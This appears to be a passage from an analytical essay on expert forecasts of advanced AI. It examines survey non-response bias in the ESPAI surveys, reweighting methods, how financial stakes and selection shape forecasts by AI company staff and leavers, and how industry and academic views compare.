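Suppose people who reply to a survey give HLMI a 50% chance by 2045 on average, and those who don't reply would have given 40%. With a 60% response rate, the survey's average is 4 percentage points higher than it would be if everyone invited had replied. The error is 8.5 points with a 15% response rate, 9 points with 10%, and 9.6 points with 4%. At rates this low, a few points' change in the response rate barely affects the error. The error depends mainly on how much the two groups' forecasts differ, which can't be determined from the response rate alone.

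### What ESPAI's checks found

AI Impacts tried to keep that difference small by giving people reasons to reply that had little to do with their views. In 2023 it offered $50 to a random 5% of its list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took a median of 16 minutes. Offering more may not help. The lead author wrote in a discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) that a $100 offer the year before had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

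The vague invitation should also help limit self-selection. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned human extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. So few people could have quit because they objected to the questions. But about 15,200 people never opened the survey, and the dropout figures don't cover them.

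Some recipients may have recognised the organisers or followed the links to earlier rounds. In 2022 AI Impacts tried different combinations of logos and affiliations, including those of groups known for their concern about AI risk, and saw no systematic effect on response rates. This wasn't a careful experiment, because AI Impacts was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

As a more direct check, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had replied in 2023 and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person on the list, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

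Differences in response rates between groups bias the result only if the groups also answer differently. Women expected less extreme outcomes from HLMI, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people on the list. Citation counts had no significant effect on the HLMI date, but each of the four groups compared had fewer than 65 people, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

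Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others. They made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and gave a region. If they were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, they would have made up about 46% had everyone been equally likely to reply. Correcting for this would move the date earlier by roughly 0.07 × 11 years, or a bit under a year.

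The shortage of industry researchers is harder to assess. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both industry and academia, but "industry" includes people who build fraud detectors for banks as well as those who train frontier models, so this is weak evidence about frontier companies. Researchers at those companies may also be less likely than academics to be invited and to reply. If they were half as likely to have a recent paper at one of the six venues, and about 60% as likely to reply, they would have about 30% of their proper weight relative to academics.

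Critics have worried most about the survey's estimates of extinction risk, because people who fear AI may be more willing to answer. AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, while the median for those who had thought about it a lot was 9%. The 5% median can't be due to people with a strong interest in AI risk, since it stays the same without them.

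This is a good check, but a median can stay the same while the number of people with high estimates changes, and the check covers risk, not dates. It also doesn't explain why Portfolio reports a median of 10% for 2024. Researchers may have become more worried, or the mix of people who replied may have changed as the response rate fell. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, even a small shift could double the median.

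### How strong the bias would have to be

In the discussion under Grace's post, the critic who mentioned medical journals argued that unconcerned researchers had probably ignored the survey. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked in reply how large the bias could be. About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Christiano supposed that people with this view were three times as likely to answer the survey as everyone else.

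Imagine 1,000 invitations under that assumption. If 182 of the recipients hold the view and 33% of them reply, that makes 60 replies. The other 818 reply at a rate of 11%, which makes 90. The survey then has a 15% response rate and reports that 60 out of 150 people, or 40%, hold the view. The true share is only 18%. (Christiano rounded it to 20%.)

In general, if a share s of respondents hold a view, and people who hold it are k times as likely to reply, the true share is

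p = s / (s + k(1 − s))

If 40% of respondents hold a view, and people who hold it are 1.5 times as likely to reply as those who don't, the true share among everyone invited is 31%. If they are twice as likely to reply, the true share is 25%. If they are instead less likely to reply by a factor of 1.5, it is 50%.

Christiano thought even a factor of two would be surprising, because the invitation mentioned only AI progress and the largest demographic differences were around a factor of 1.5. Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but thinks there are too few of them to matter much. The formula supports Grace's view. Only 10.3% of respondents had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Suppose all of them were among the worried 40% and were three times as likely to reply as anyone else. Giving each of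 them a third of the weight of other respondents lowers the worried share from 40% to about 36%.

The critic also cited the impressions of two computer science professors, whose colleagues seemed less worried than the survey suggests. Grace asked why this source should be less biased. A professor's colleagues are not a random sample.

The same reasoning works for dates. Suppose the median date in a survey is 2045, and people who expect HLMI before then are 1.5 times as likely to reply as those who expect it later. Then only 40% of the full list expects HLMI before 2045. The median for the full list is the 58th percentile of the replies, which could be several years after 2045 because the answers are so spread out.

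Selection can be much stronger when people know the topic in advance, as they did at the Harvard event on AI risk. The audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was about 50%, against 5% in the 2023 survey. In the 2024 ESPAI, 26% of researchers put the chance at 25% or more. For such people to make up half of an audience drawn from a similar population, they would have to be almost three times as likely to attend as everyone else. That is an underestimate for the Harvard event, where half the audience put the chance at about 50% or more, not just 25%. Selection may not explain the whole gap. But a factor of three is quite believable for an evening of talks about AI risk, though Christiano found it implausible for a survey with a vague invitation.

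Smartmania reports similar figures from AI company staff whom Palisade interviewed on film, a group Palisade calls unrepresentative. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind at 10% or more. The interviews show that some people who know the systems well are very worried, but not how common that worry is among their colleagues.

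### Reweighting the answers

When a survey has too few people from some group, analysts can give each of that group's answers more weight. Let P be the group's share of the population the survey is meant to describe, and S its share of the replies. Each answer from the group then gets the weight

w = P / S

A group with half its proper share gets a weight of 2. For timelines, this amounts to averaging the groups' curves according to their proper shares. With company staff and academics as the only two groups, the chance of HLMI by year t is

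F(t) = P × F_company(t) + (1 − P) × F_academic(t)

Here is an invented survey of 1,000 people, of whom 40 work at frontier AI companies. The last three columns show the combined forecast if company staff are given 4% (their unweighted share), 20% or 40% of the total weight.

| Chance of HLMI by | Company staff | Academics | 4% company | 20% company | 40% company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 65% | 25% | 27% | 33% | 41% |
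| 2040 | 80% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 56% |
| 2045 | 88% | 50% | 52% | 58% | 65% |
| Year of even odds | before 2035 | 2045 | 2044 | 2041 | 2038 |

The combined date moves from 2044 to 2038 although nobody's answer has changed. So if company staff are 4% of a survey's respondents, they have almost no effect on its combined date, even if they expect HLMI more than ten years sooner than academics.

Weighting makes the survey less precise. For company staff to count for 20% of the result, each of their answers has to count five times, while each academic's counts 0.83 times. If individual answers vary about equally in both groups, the random error is then as large as in an unweighted survey of 600 people. At 40%, each company answer counts ten times, the error is as large as in an unweighted survey of about 230 people, and a few unusual engineers could noticeably change the result.

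Choosing P is harder because there is no census of AI experts like the one analysts can use to weight an election poll. They could weight all experts equally, in which case academics would probably dominate, or give more weight to people who know more about the newest systems. *Studying People to Study AI* compares industry researchers' numbers with their influence, and weighting by influence would give them still more weight. Equal weighting is appropriate for learning what the research community believes, but getting the most accurate forecast requires giving more weight to the best forecasters, who can only be identified from a track record.

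Joshua Blake, another commenter on Grace's post, wanted to see the 2023 results reweighted. He expected reweighting to change little except to make the results somewhat more uncertain, because women were less likely to reply and gave less certain answers.

### What weights cannot repair

Weighting can't make up for a group with no respondents in a survey. If a group has a few respondents, giving their answers more weight helps only if they resemble the colleagues who are missing. Company researchers who still publish at academic conferences may work on less secret projects than those who don't, and may see less of the newest models. Counting their answers five times could make the combined forecast worse.

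Weighting also requires traits that analysts can look up for people who didn't reply. Gender, employer and citations are often public, but beliefs about HLMI mostly aren't. If sceptics among male academics in Europe ignore the survey more often than optimists do, weighting by gender, employer and region won't correct the resulting bias.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI research, had given a keynote speech at the first of Müller and Bostrom's conferences but refused to fill in their questionnaire. He called it biased and "a waste of time", and said that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. His extreme view is missing from their results because it led him not to respond.

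Other researchers have also refused for reasons tied to their views. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take its survey a link to explain why, and 12 used it. Two of them refused partly because of the effects they expected such research to have, which AI Impacts lists as advocacy for slowing AI down and long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems".

The most direct remedy is to press people who didn't reply to answer. Müller and Bostrom randomly picked 28 of them, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and wrote to them personally. Three answered. The one from the philosophy conference gave a 50% date 55 years later than that group's median, while the two highly cited authors gave dates that were on average earlier than their group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the idea that people who hadn't replied expected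 later dates, but said the sample was too small to be confident. The 25 people who still didn't answer are also the most likely to resemble Dreyfus.

A larger version of this could work better. The critic of the 2023 survey suggested inviting a random 4,000 researchers and paying them $100 each. If 30% replied, the payments would total $120,000, less than the roughly $138,000 the critic estimated AI Impacts had paid its respondents. But 30% may be optimistic, given the disappointing result of the earlier $100 offer. AI Impacts has proposed paying some respondents much more than $50 and measuring whether their answers differ.

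## How a financial stake can change a forecast

Even if a survey listed exactly the right experts and all of them replied, their answers could still reflect what they stand to gain. This is the incentive effect, the term I in the sum for the gap between groups. Money can affect a forecast in several ways, and they don't all push it in the same direction.

### Shares, motives and silence

The most direct financial incentive to forecast early AGI is that it can raise a company's value. Suppose investors expect an AI company to make a one-off profit of $1 trillion in the year it builds AGI, and they discount future money at 15% a year. That profit is worth about $247 billion today if they expect AGI in ten years, and about $497 billion if they expect it in five. Even without any technical progress, an executive who persuades them to bring the date forward by those five years doubles what the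 profit adds to the company's value.

Founders and chief executives have a financial reason to name early dates, especially while raising money. An ordinary engineer has almost no such reason, because her answer to an anonymous survey won't move the share price, however many shares she owns. If money affects her answer, it probably does so through motivated reasoning, by biasing what she sincerely believes.

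Motivated reasoning may also affect forecasts of timing and risk differently. The engineer would like to believe that AI will soon be very valuable and that she isn't helping to build something that could kill people. Her shares could therefore make her forecast date too early and her risk estimate too low.

Companies can also use money and employment terms to limit who speaks. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, published a blog post that forecast AI progress up to 2026 and promised a sequel about later years. OpenAI hired him about a year later. He couldn't speculate freely in public while he worked there, and the sequel never appeared, as Alexander recalls in *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo resigned in 2024 and risked millions of dollars in equity by rejecting a clause that would have barred him from disparaging the company, according to Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*.

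Informal pressure has some of the same effects. Zvi writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage current staff from discussing existential risk, mostly through workplace culture, and that some staff, especially at Anthropic, lack permission to discuss it. The public therefore hears much more from chief executives and people who have quit than from other current staff.

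Companies that sell shares to the public list risks in their prospectuses partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits. Anthropic's prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Because of this legal motive, the entry is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic's executives think extinction is.

### Being paid to stand out

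A forecaster who owns no shares can still profit from attention. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists whose employers pay them partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity they attract by being right. The economists have the same information and privately agree, but they publish different forecasts because a correct forecast attracts more attention when few others made it.

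In an invented example, ten forecasters all believe that a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving in the 2030s, a 50% chance in the 2040s and a 30% chance in the 2050s. Those who name the right decade equally share publicity worth $100,000.

If all ten say the 2040s, each can expect 0.5 × $100,000 / 10, or $5,000. A forecaster who switches to the 2050s can expect 0.3 × $100,000, or $30,000, because nobody else would share the prize. Others then have a reason to move too, until the forecasts look like this:

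| Decade | Probability | Forecasters naming it | Expected publicity for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030s | 20% | 2 | $10,000 |
| 2040s | 50% | 5 | $10,000 |
| 2050s | 30% | 3 | $10,000 |

No forecaster can gain by changing their forecast again. Half of them now name a decade they think is less likely than the 2040s, even though their beliefs haven't changed.

If employers also pay $50,000 to anyone who names the right decade, however many others name it, nine forecasters say the 2040s and one says the 2050s. If that payment is above $125,000, all ten say the 2040s. When employers differ in what they reward, the forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity make the forecasts furthest from the consensus.

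Laster, Bennett and Geoum checked this against 20 years of forecasts of US economic growth. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual's forecasts, yet many forecasters regularly published figures quite different from the average. The size of the difference varied with the type of employer, as the model predicts.

The model only partly fits AI forecasting. Its forecasts fall on both sides of the consensus, while leaders of AI companies mostly predict earlier dates, so a wish for attention can't fully explain their forecasts. These leaders also have information that other forecasters lack, whereas the economists in the model all have the same information. Finally, forecasters in the model benefit from publicity only if their forecast turns out to be right. An executive who predicts AGI in two years gets headlines immediately, which makes an extreme forecast more tempting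 than it is in the model.

### Medicine, finance and energy

Outside AI, the best-known measurements of how experts with a stake differ from those without one come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), written for Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, reviewed 75 papers comparing drug and device studies with and without industry sponsorship. Sponsored studies reported favourable results for a product's effectiveness 1.27 times as often as unsponsored ones. If 50 in 100 unsponsored studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often.

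Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard quality checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). So any bias from sponsorship may come from choices those checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one. Sponsors may also be better at picking drugs that work, which would explain part of the difference in results without bias.

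Forecasts of AI timelines aren't based on trials, so these ratios can't be used to estimate how many years a financial stake adds to or takes off a forecast. They are more relevant to the tests that AI companies run on their own models, since a company chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. Even that comparison is limited, because outsiders can often repeat a drug trial but can't test a model that a company doesn't share.

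Financial analysts are a closer match because they make forecasts. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) examines US companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. The bank that manages such a sale, the underwriter, often also employs analysts who advise investors on whether to buy the shares. Soon after the sale, analysts at the lead underwriters issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other firms. Over the next year, the shares that underwriters' analysts recommended returned about 5% less than those of companies of similar size, while the shares that other analysts recommended returned about 13% more.

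To test whether the underwriters simply had worse analysts, Michaely and Womack compared each bank's recommendations of its clients with its recommendations of other companies. At most banks, the recommendations of non-clients did better. This doesn't show that the analysts were lying, because the result could come from a selection effect. A company tends to hire the bank that thinks most highly of it, so the underwriter's analysts may have been sincerely too optimistic from the start.

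The comparison with AI is limited because AI forecasts are harder to score. These analysts' forecasts could be checked against share prices within a year, and a bank's forecasts for its clients could be compared with its forecasts for other companies. The head of an AI company forecasts one technology, in which the company always has a stake, and it may not be possible to check the forecast for a decade.

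In forecasts of nuclear power costs, the experts with the most obvious stake were the least optimistic. *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three American and European studies in which experts estimated costs in 2030. After allowing for other differences, industry experts expected costs 32% higher than academics did, and public-sector experts expected costs 14% higher. For solar power, *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions on experts' estimates of the future costs of photovoltaics* (Verdolini and colleagues, 2015) combined five studies with 65 experts and found that the type of employer made no difference to the central estimates.

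People who have built reactors know how often reactors run over budget, and this knowledge may outweigh any wish to make nuclear power look cheap. Or the industry may want subsidies, which a high cost estimate would help justify. Either way, one can't tell from a stake's existence alone whether it raises or lowers an estimate. But AI companies may differ from nuclear ones. Nobody has built AGI, so their staff have no record of late and expensive AGI projects to make them more cautious, and more of their wealth may depend on what investors expect of the technology.

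A smaller example comes from biostasis, the preservation of people after legal death in the hope that future technology can revive them. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 people in the field, 23% of whom had a role in funding or investment. The researchers acknowledge that people who enter the field are probably more optimistic than other scientists. Even so, most respondents thought provably reversible preservation of a whole mammal was decades away. A late date harms this field less than it would harm an AI company, because the biostasis field already preserves people on the understanding that revival may be far off.

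### People who left

A better test for AI forecasts is to follow one person whose financial stake changes. If owning shares had been making someone's predicted dates earlier, those dates should move later once the person no longer owns the shares, or at least once they have shown they are willing to lose them.

Kokotajlo is the best-documented case. His refusal to sign could have cost him $2 million in equity, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He then founded a non-profit, the AI Futures Project. About a year after leaving, he published his most famous forecast, *AI 2027*, with Alexander and other colleagues (Kokotajlo et al., 2025). It described AI automating AI research and soon far surpassing people. They later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

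His next forecasts were for a different milestone, the Automated Coder, which AI reaches when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives his median before and after the change, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports another small shift in the group's forecasts. Zvi reports his latest position in *AI #194*.

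| When | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 most likely, median somewhat later | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | Median of late 2029 | AI Futures Project |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 | AI Futures Project |
| Mid-2026 | Group's overall timelines | Slightly earlier than before | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |
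| November 2026 | Intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) | 2027 as his baseline scenario | Zvi |

Only the second and third rows are directly comparable, and they show the forecast moving by more than a year in about three months. The whole table is not one series, because a most likely year, a median and a baseline scenario are different things. Journalists have had trouble with this, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* of substantial errors in news articles about their revisions.

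Kokotajlo kept forecasting early dates after he had put his OpenAI shares at risk, so the equity is a poor explanation for them. Since then, he has moved his dates both earlier and later without changing employers.

The November forecast followed a report by METR, a group that tests AI models and had been given unusual access to Anthropic's internal data.

 

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that many other people also moved their forecast dates earlier. New evidence explains these changes much better than financial stakes do. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not defending an earlier forecast of one.

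But the evidence came from Anthropic, which had a financial stake and the right to redact anything in the report. It removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR's researchers saw most of the data they had asked for, but everyone else had to rely on the researchers' judgement. A company can influence people who own none of its shares by choosing what they see.

Leaving a company does not remove every financial tie. Alexander mentions that Jonas Vollmer, a member of Kokotajlo's team, works at a venture capital firm that invested early in Anthropic. That is a weak link to Kokotajlo's own forecasts, but people overlook such links once they consider someone independent.

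Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested (become his to keep). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he stood to gain if public excitement about AI raises the value of all the leading companies.

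Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is mainly a claim about danger, but it also implies a date, because AI would have to be extremely capable by 2030 to do that. Holding this view doesn't depend on having left Anthropic, since Evan Hubinger, who still worked there as the leader of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

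Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023, after a decade there, to warn about AI's dangers. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He held the later forecast for most of his time at Google, while he had a financial stake in AI, and moved to an earlier one around the time he left. If money had been driving his forecast, one would expect roughly the opposite.

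### Views that came before the money

Some people with a large stake today held similar views before they had it. Alexander points out that Dario Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence could destroy humanity in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, Amodei worried publicly about how to get competing AI organisations to cooperate on safety.

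The 2013 discussion is evidence that Amodei was concerned about AI risk eight years before he co-founded Anthropic, so his financial stake in the company can't have caused that early concern. But the discussion doesn't show that he already expected powerful AI by the late 2020s, and his job could still have influenced his current timeline.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is a better test case because he wrote down a date. At the end of 2011 he said on his blog that he was once again leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged, with a mean of 2028. DeepMind was then about a year old, and Google didn't buy it until 2014. In a 2023 podcast interview he still gave it a 50% chance by 2028, and said he had formed the view around 2001.

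Legg's stake grew enormously over those years and his date hardly moved, so the stake didn't create his forecast. It could still have helped to preserve the forecast. Nobody can tell whether, if he had held no shares in an AI company, he would have lost confidence during a disappointing year and pushed the date back.

Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, now runs an AI company worth about $3 billion, according to Alexander. It develops "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves, as an alternative to the large language models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. If language models reached AGI in 2028, his company would lose much of its purpose. LeCun therefore has a financial interest in doubting current methods, though he also needs investors to believe that his own will work before their money runs out.

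But LeCun doubted that language models would lead to human-level AI long before he founded the company, while he was working for Meta, which was spending billions of dollars on them. If Amodei's early views show that he is sincere, then LeCun's show that he is too. Since they disagree, we can't use their sincerity to decide which of them is right.

### Alexander's case against a corporate plot

By autumn 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for the industry to slow down, and many commentators suspected a commercial motive. Alexander describes three versions of this suspicion: that the companies were advertising how powerful their products are, distracting people from present harms, or seeking rules that only large companies could meet. He argues that all three are clearly false, because independent experts are just as worried, the leaders were worried before they had companies,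 and such plots would be extremely foolish.

His main evidence for the first point is the 2024 round of ESPAI. More than half of the researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. He also cites Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field who began warning about AI in 2023, and lists people who have left AI companies.

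Some of these people are less independent than Alexander suggests. He says that Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company, but Hinton worked for Google until he resigned. He cites Paul Christiano for leaving OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, but Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Alexander also helped write *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, another of his examples. Bengio and the survey are stronger evidence, although only about a tenth of the researchers invited to take the survey responded.

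The argument is still fairly convincing when applied to risk. If only people with shares in AI companies worried about extinction, we would suspect that their shares had influenced their views. But academics worry too, so the companies' warnings can be explained without a commercial motive.

Alexander's comparison doesn't carry over to timelines, because outsiders worry about as much as insiders but expect the technology much later. The researchers who gave those high estimates of risk also gave 2042 as the date for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, while company leaders were talking about the next few years. Applied to dates, the comparison would make the incentive explanation look better, though the researchers answered in 2024 and had not seen the progress since. This isn't a flaw in Alexander's argument, since he was defending the warnings, but the comparison doesn't support people who cite it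 to defend an early date.

Sincere warnings can also be profitable. Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* says that a controlled slowdown would help the leading companies keep their lead and spend less on expensive research before selling shares to the public. It also says that people shouldn't dismiss the safety concerns.

Anthropic's lobbying shows how executives may sincerely fear catastrophe and still prefer rules that make their own company hard to stop. According to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the company circulated a draft federal law under which the government could halt the training of a model only by proving an imminent risk to a court in Washington. Each order would expire after 45 days, and states would lose their own power to halt dangerous models.

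Zvi disputes the theory that AI companies' warnings are marketing, arguing that companies trying to spread fear would not discourage their staff from talking about it. This is a good objection to the simplest version of the theory, but a company that wanted to control its message might discourage its staff and leave the warnings to its chief executive. A large stake in AI doesn't always lead to warnings. Tom's Hardware reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies, called the fears a distraction.

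### The leavers are selected too

Vinay Prasad argues in *There will always be an AI whistleblower* that people who quit in protest are not a random sample of staff. People who work on AI think it is powerful, so some of them will expect it to do great harm. Those people are the most likely to quit and to get press coverage. Prasad isn't surprised that one can find two dozen such people in three years, and asks what the average employee believes.

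The formula for uneven response rates gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose 80% of the people who leave AI companies publicly expect catastrophe, and that people with this view are 20 times as likely to leave publicly as their colleagues. The share of all staff who hold it is then

0.8 / (0.8 + 20 × 0.2) = 17%

The factor of 20 is made up, but a factor that large is much more plausible for resigning in public than for answering a survey.

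Early believers are selected in a similar way. Among people who had an opinion about AI in 2013, those who thought it could transform or destroy the world were the most likely to found AI companies. Amodei's record is therefore a reason to attribute part of the gap to the selection effect, S, instead of the incentive effect, I. It doesn't support attributing any of the gap to the knowledge effect, K, which is the part that would give outsiders a reason to adopt his dates.

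Prasad's objection has limits, since not everyone who leaves expects extinction. Zvi writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned over its safety culture although he isn't very worried about existential risk. News coverage may also miss some people who leave. Alberto argues in *The Singularity Paradox* that reporters prefer stories about people who move between AI companies, so those who leave the industry altogether get less attention.

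There is also evidence from employees who stayed. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a public statement about the pace of AI development, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026). The chief scientists of several companies signed. But people who sign give up much less than people who resign, 267 of the signatures were anonymous, and the list has no information about colleagues who chose not to sign.

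Palisade Research admits that the interviews it filmed with current and former staff have the same weakness. Smartmania notes that Palisade is not a neutral host either, since it broadly agrees with Coxon. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that the participants said their fears were sincere and not marketing, and that AI companies celebrate the people who build new models more than those who urge caution. If companies do this, an employee who wants to advance has a reason to sound less worried.

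Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* considers Mary Phuong's answer to the suspicion that experts' claims about AI are marketing the most honest one. She advised viewers to distrust her because Google DeepMind pays her. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because viewers can't tell from it which way to correct. They should move her dates later if her salary leads her to exaggerate what AI can do, but raise her estimate of the risk if it leads her to play down the danger of her own work.

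According to Smartmania, her colleague Neel Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. He may well be right that it does. But he needs that belief to keep his job with a clear conscience, and he would probably find it hard to tell whether the job had made him more inclined to believe it.

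## Do company staff expect faster progress than other experts?

Surveys that record where people work are a better guide to what company staff as a group expect than a few filmed employees. Most of these surveys show little difference between industry and academia. Researchers at frontier AI companies do seem to expect faster progress than academics, although few of these company researchers answer surveys. The widest gap in forecast dates is between the companies' leaders and nearly everyone else.

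### Industry and academia

In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents divided 100% among five ways that HLMI could turn out for humanity in the long run. Grace and colleagues give the median answers for people in industry and academia. (Medians don't have to add up to 100%.)

| Long-run outcome of HLMI | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
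| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

People in industry were slightly more hopeful, but they gave the same probability of an extremely bad outcome. If their jobs had led them to play down the danger, that probability would probably have been lower.

ESPAI provides less evidence on dates. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of most background traits on respondents' HLMI forecasts. The exception was the 11-year gap between people who took their first degree in Asia and everyone else. They published separate date curves by region, citations and years in the field, but not by employer. They would probably have reported an 11-year gap by employer, but might not have mentioned a gap of two or three years.

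Even if the survey showed no gap between industry staff and other experts, there would be several possible explanations. For example, a stake in AI could lead industry staff to name earlier dates, while experience of getting AI to work in real businesses could lead them to name later ones, and the two effects could cancel out.

LEAP's experts forecast measurable events, such as the share of US ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will make. The panel has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* compared every pair of groups on 68 forecasts and found a statistically significant difference at the 5% level in only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%). If the groups held identical views, chance alone would produce about 20. The researchers concluded that the groups largely predict similar futures, and questioned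 the popular belief that economists are sceptical about AI and company staff are optimistic.

But only 20 of the industry group's 76 members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 expected much faster progress but the other 56 thought like experts outside the group, the group's overall forecasts might still look typical.

A rough calculation shows how large a gap the mixture could hide. Suppose a random person from the 20 would give a faster forecast than a random expert from another group 80% of the time. Because the 20 make up only about a quarter of the industry group, a random member of the whole group would give the faster forecast just 58% of the time. With groups of this size, a significance test would detect such a small difference about 40% of the time, so the 408 comparisons should have produced roughly 90 significant differences instead of 32.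 If the 80% were 65%, the expected number would be a little under 40, which is close to the actual result.

LEAP is therefore evidence against a huge gap between staff of the leading companies and other experts, but not against a moderate one. The calculation is approximate because not every expert answered every question, and each person's answers tend to be correlated. Staff of top AI companies also made up 18% of the experts invited but 8% of those who replied, so those who replied may not be typical of company staff.

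*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey about the beliefs behind timelines. It covered 111 AI experts out of 1,090 invited, most of whom had published papers at a leading AI conference. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, AGI meant AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

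| Statement | Industry | Academics | AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 2.93 | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 2.29 | 2.40 | 3.57 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |

Industry staff and academics gave very similar answers. People in industry were slightly less likely to think AGI was too distant to worry about, but slightly more doubtful that existing methods could produce it.

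The groups were so small that these differences could easily be due to chance. All the industry averages are multiples of one-fourteenth, so that group probably had 14 members. The safety researchers' averages are consistent with a group of seven. The industry and academia averages would have to differ by about 0.7 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

The safety researchers differed from academics by more than a point on each statement, more than chance would usually produce even with seven people. Most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. People who apply for an AI safety fellowship presumably already take advanced AI seriously, so selection is the obvious explanation.

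Field also asked when people thought humanity should build AGI. These answers are preferences, so they don't belong in a comparison of timeline forecasts.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and its academic partners surveyed four groups about AI's economic effects: 69 prominent economists, 52 specialists from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 forecasters with strong records and about 400 members of the public. The survey can show whether economists disagree with AI specialists. It is less suited to testing the effect of a financial stake, because the 52 specialists include both company staff and policy experts, whose interests may be quite different.

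### Experts, superforecasters and the public

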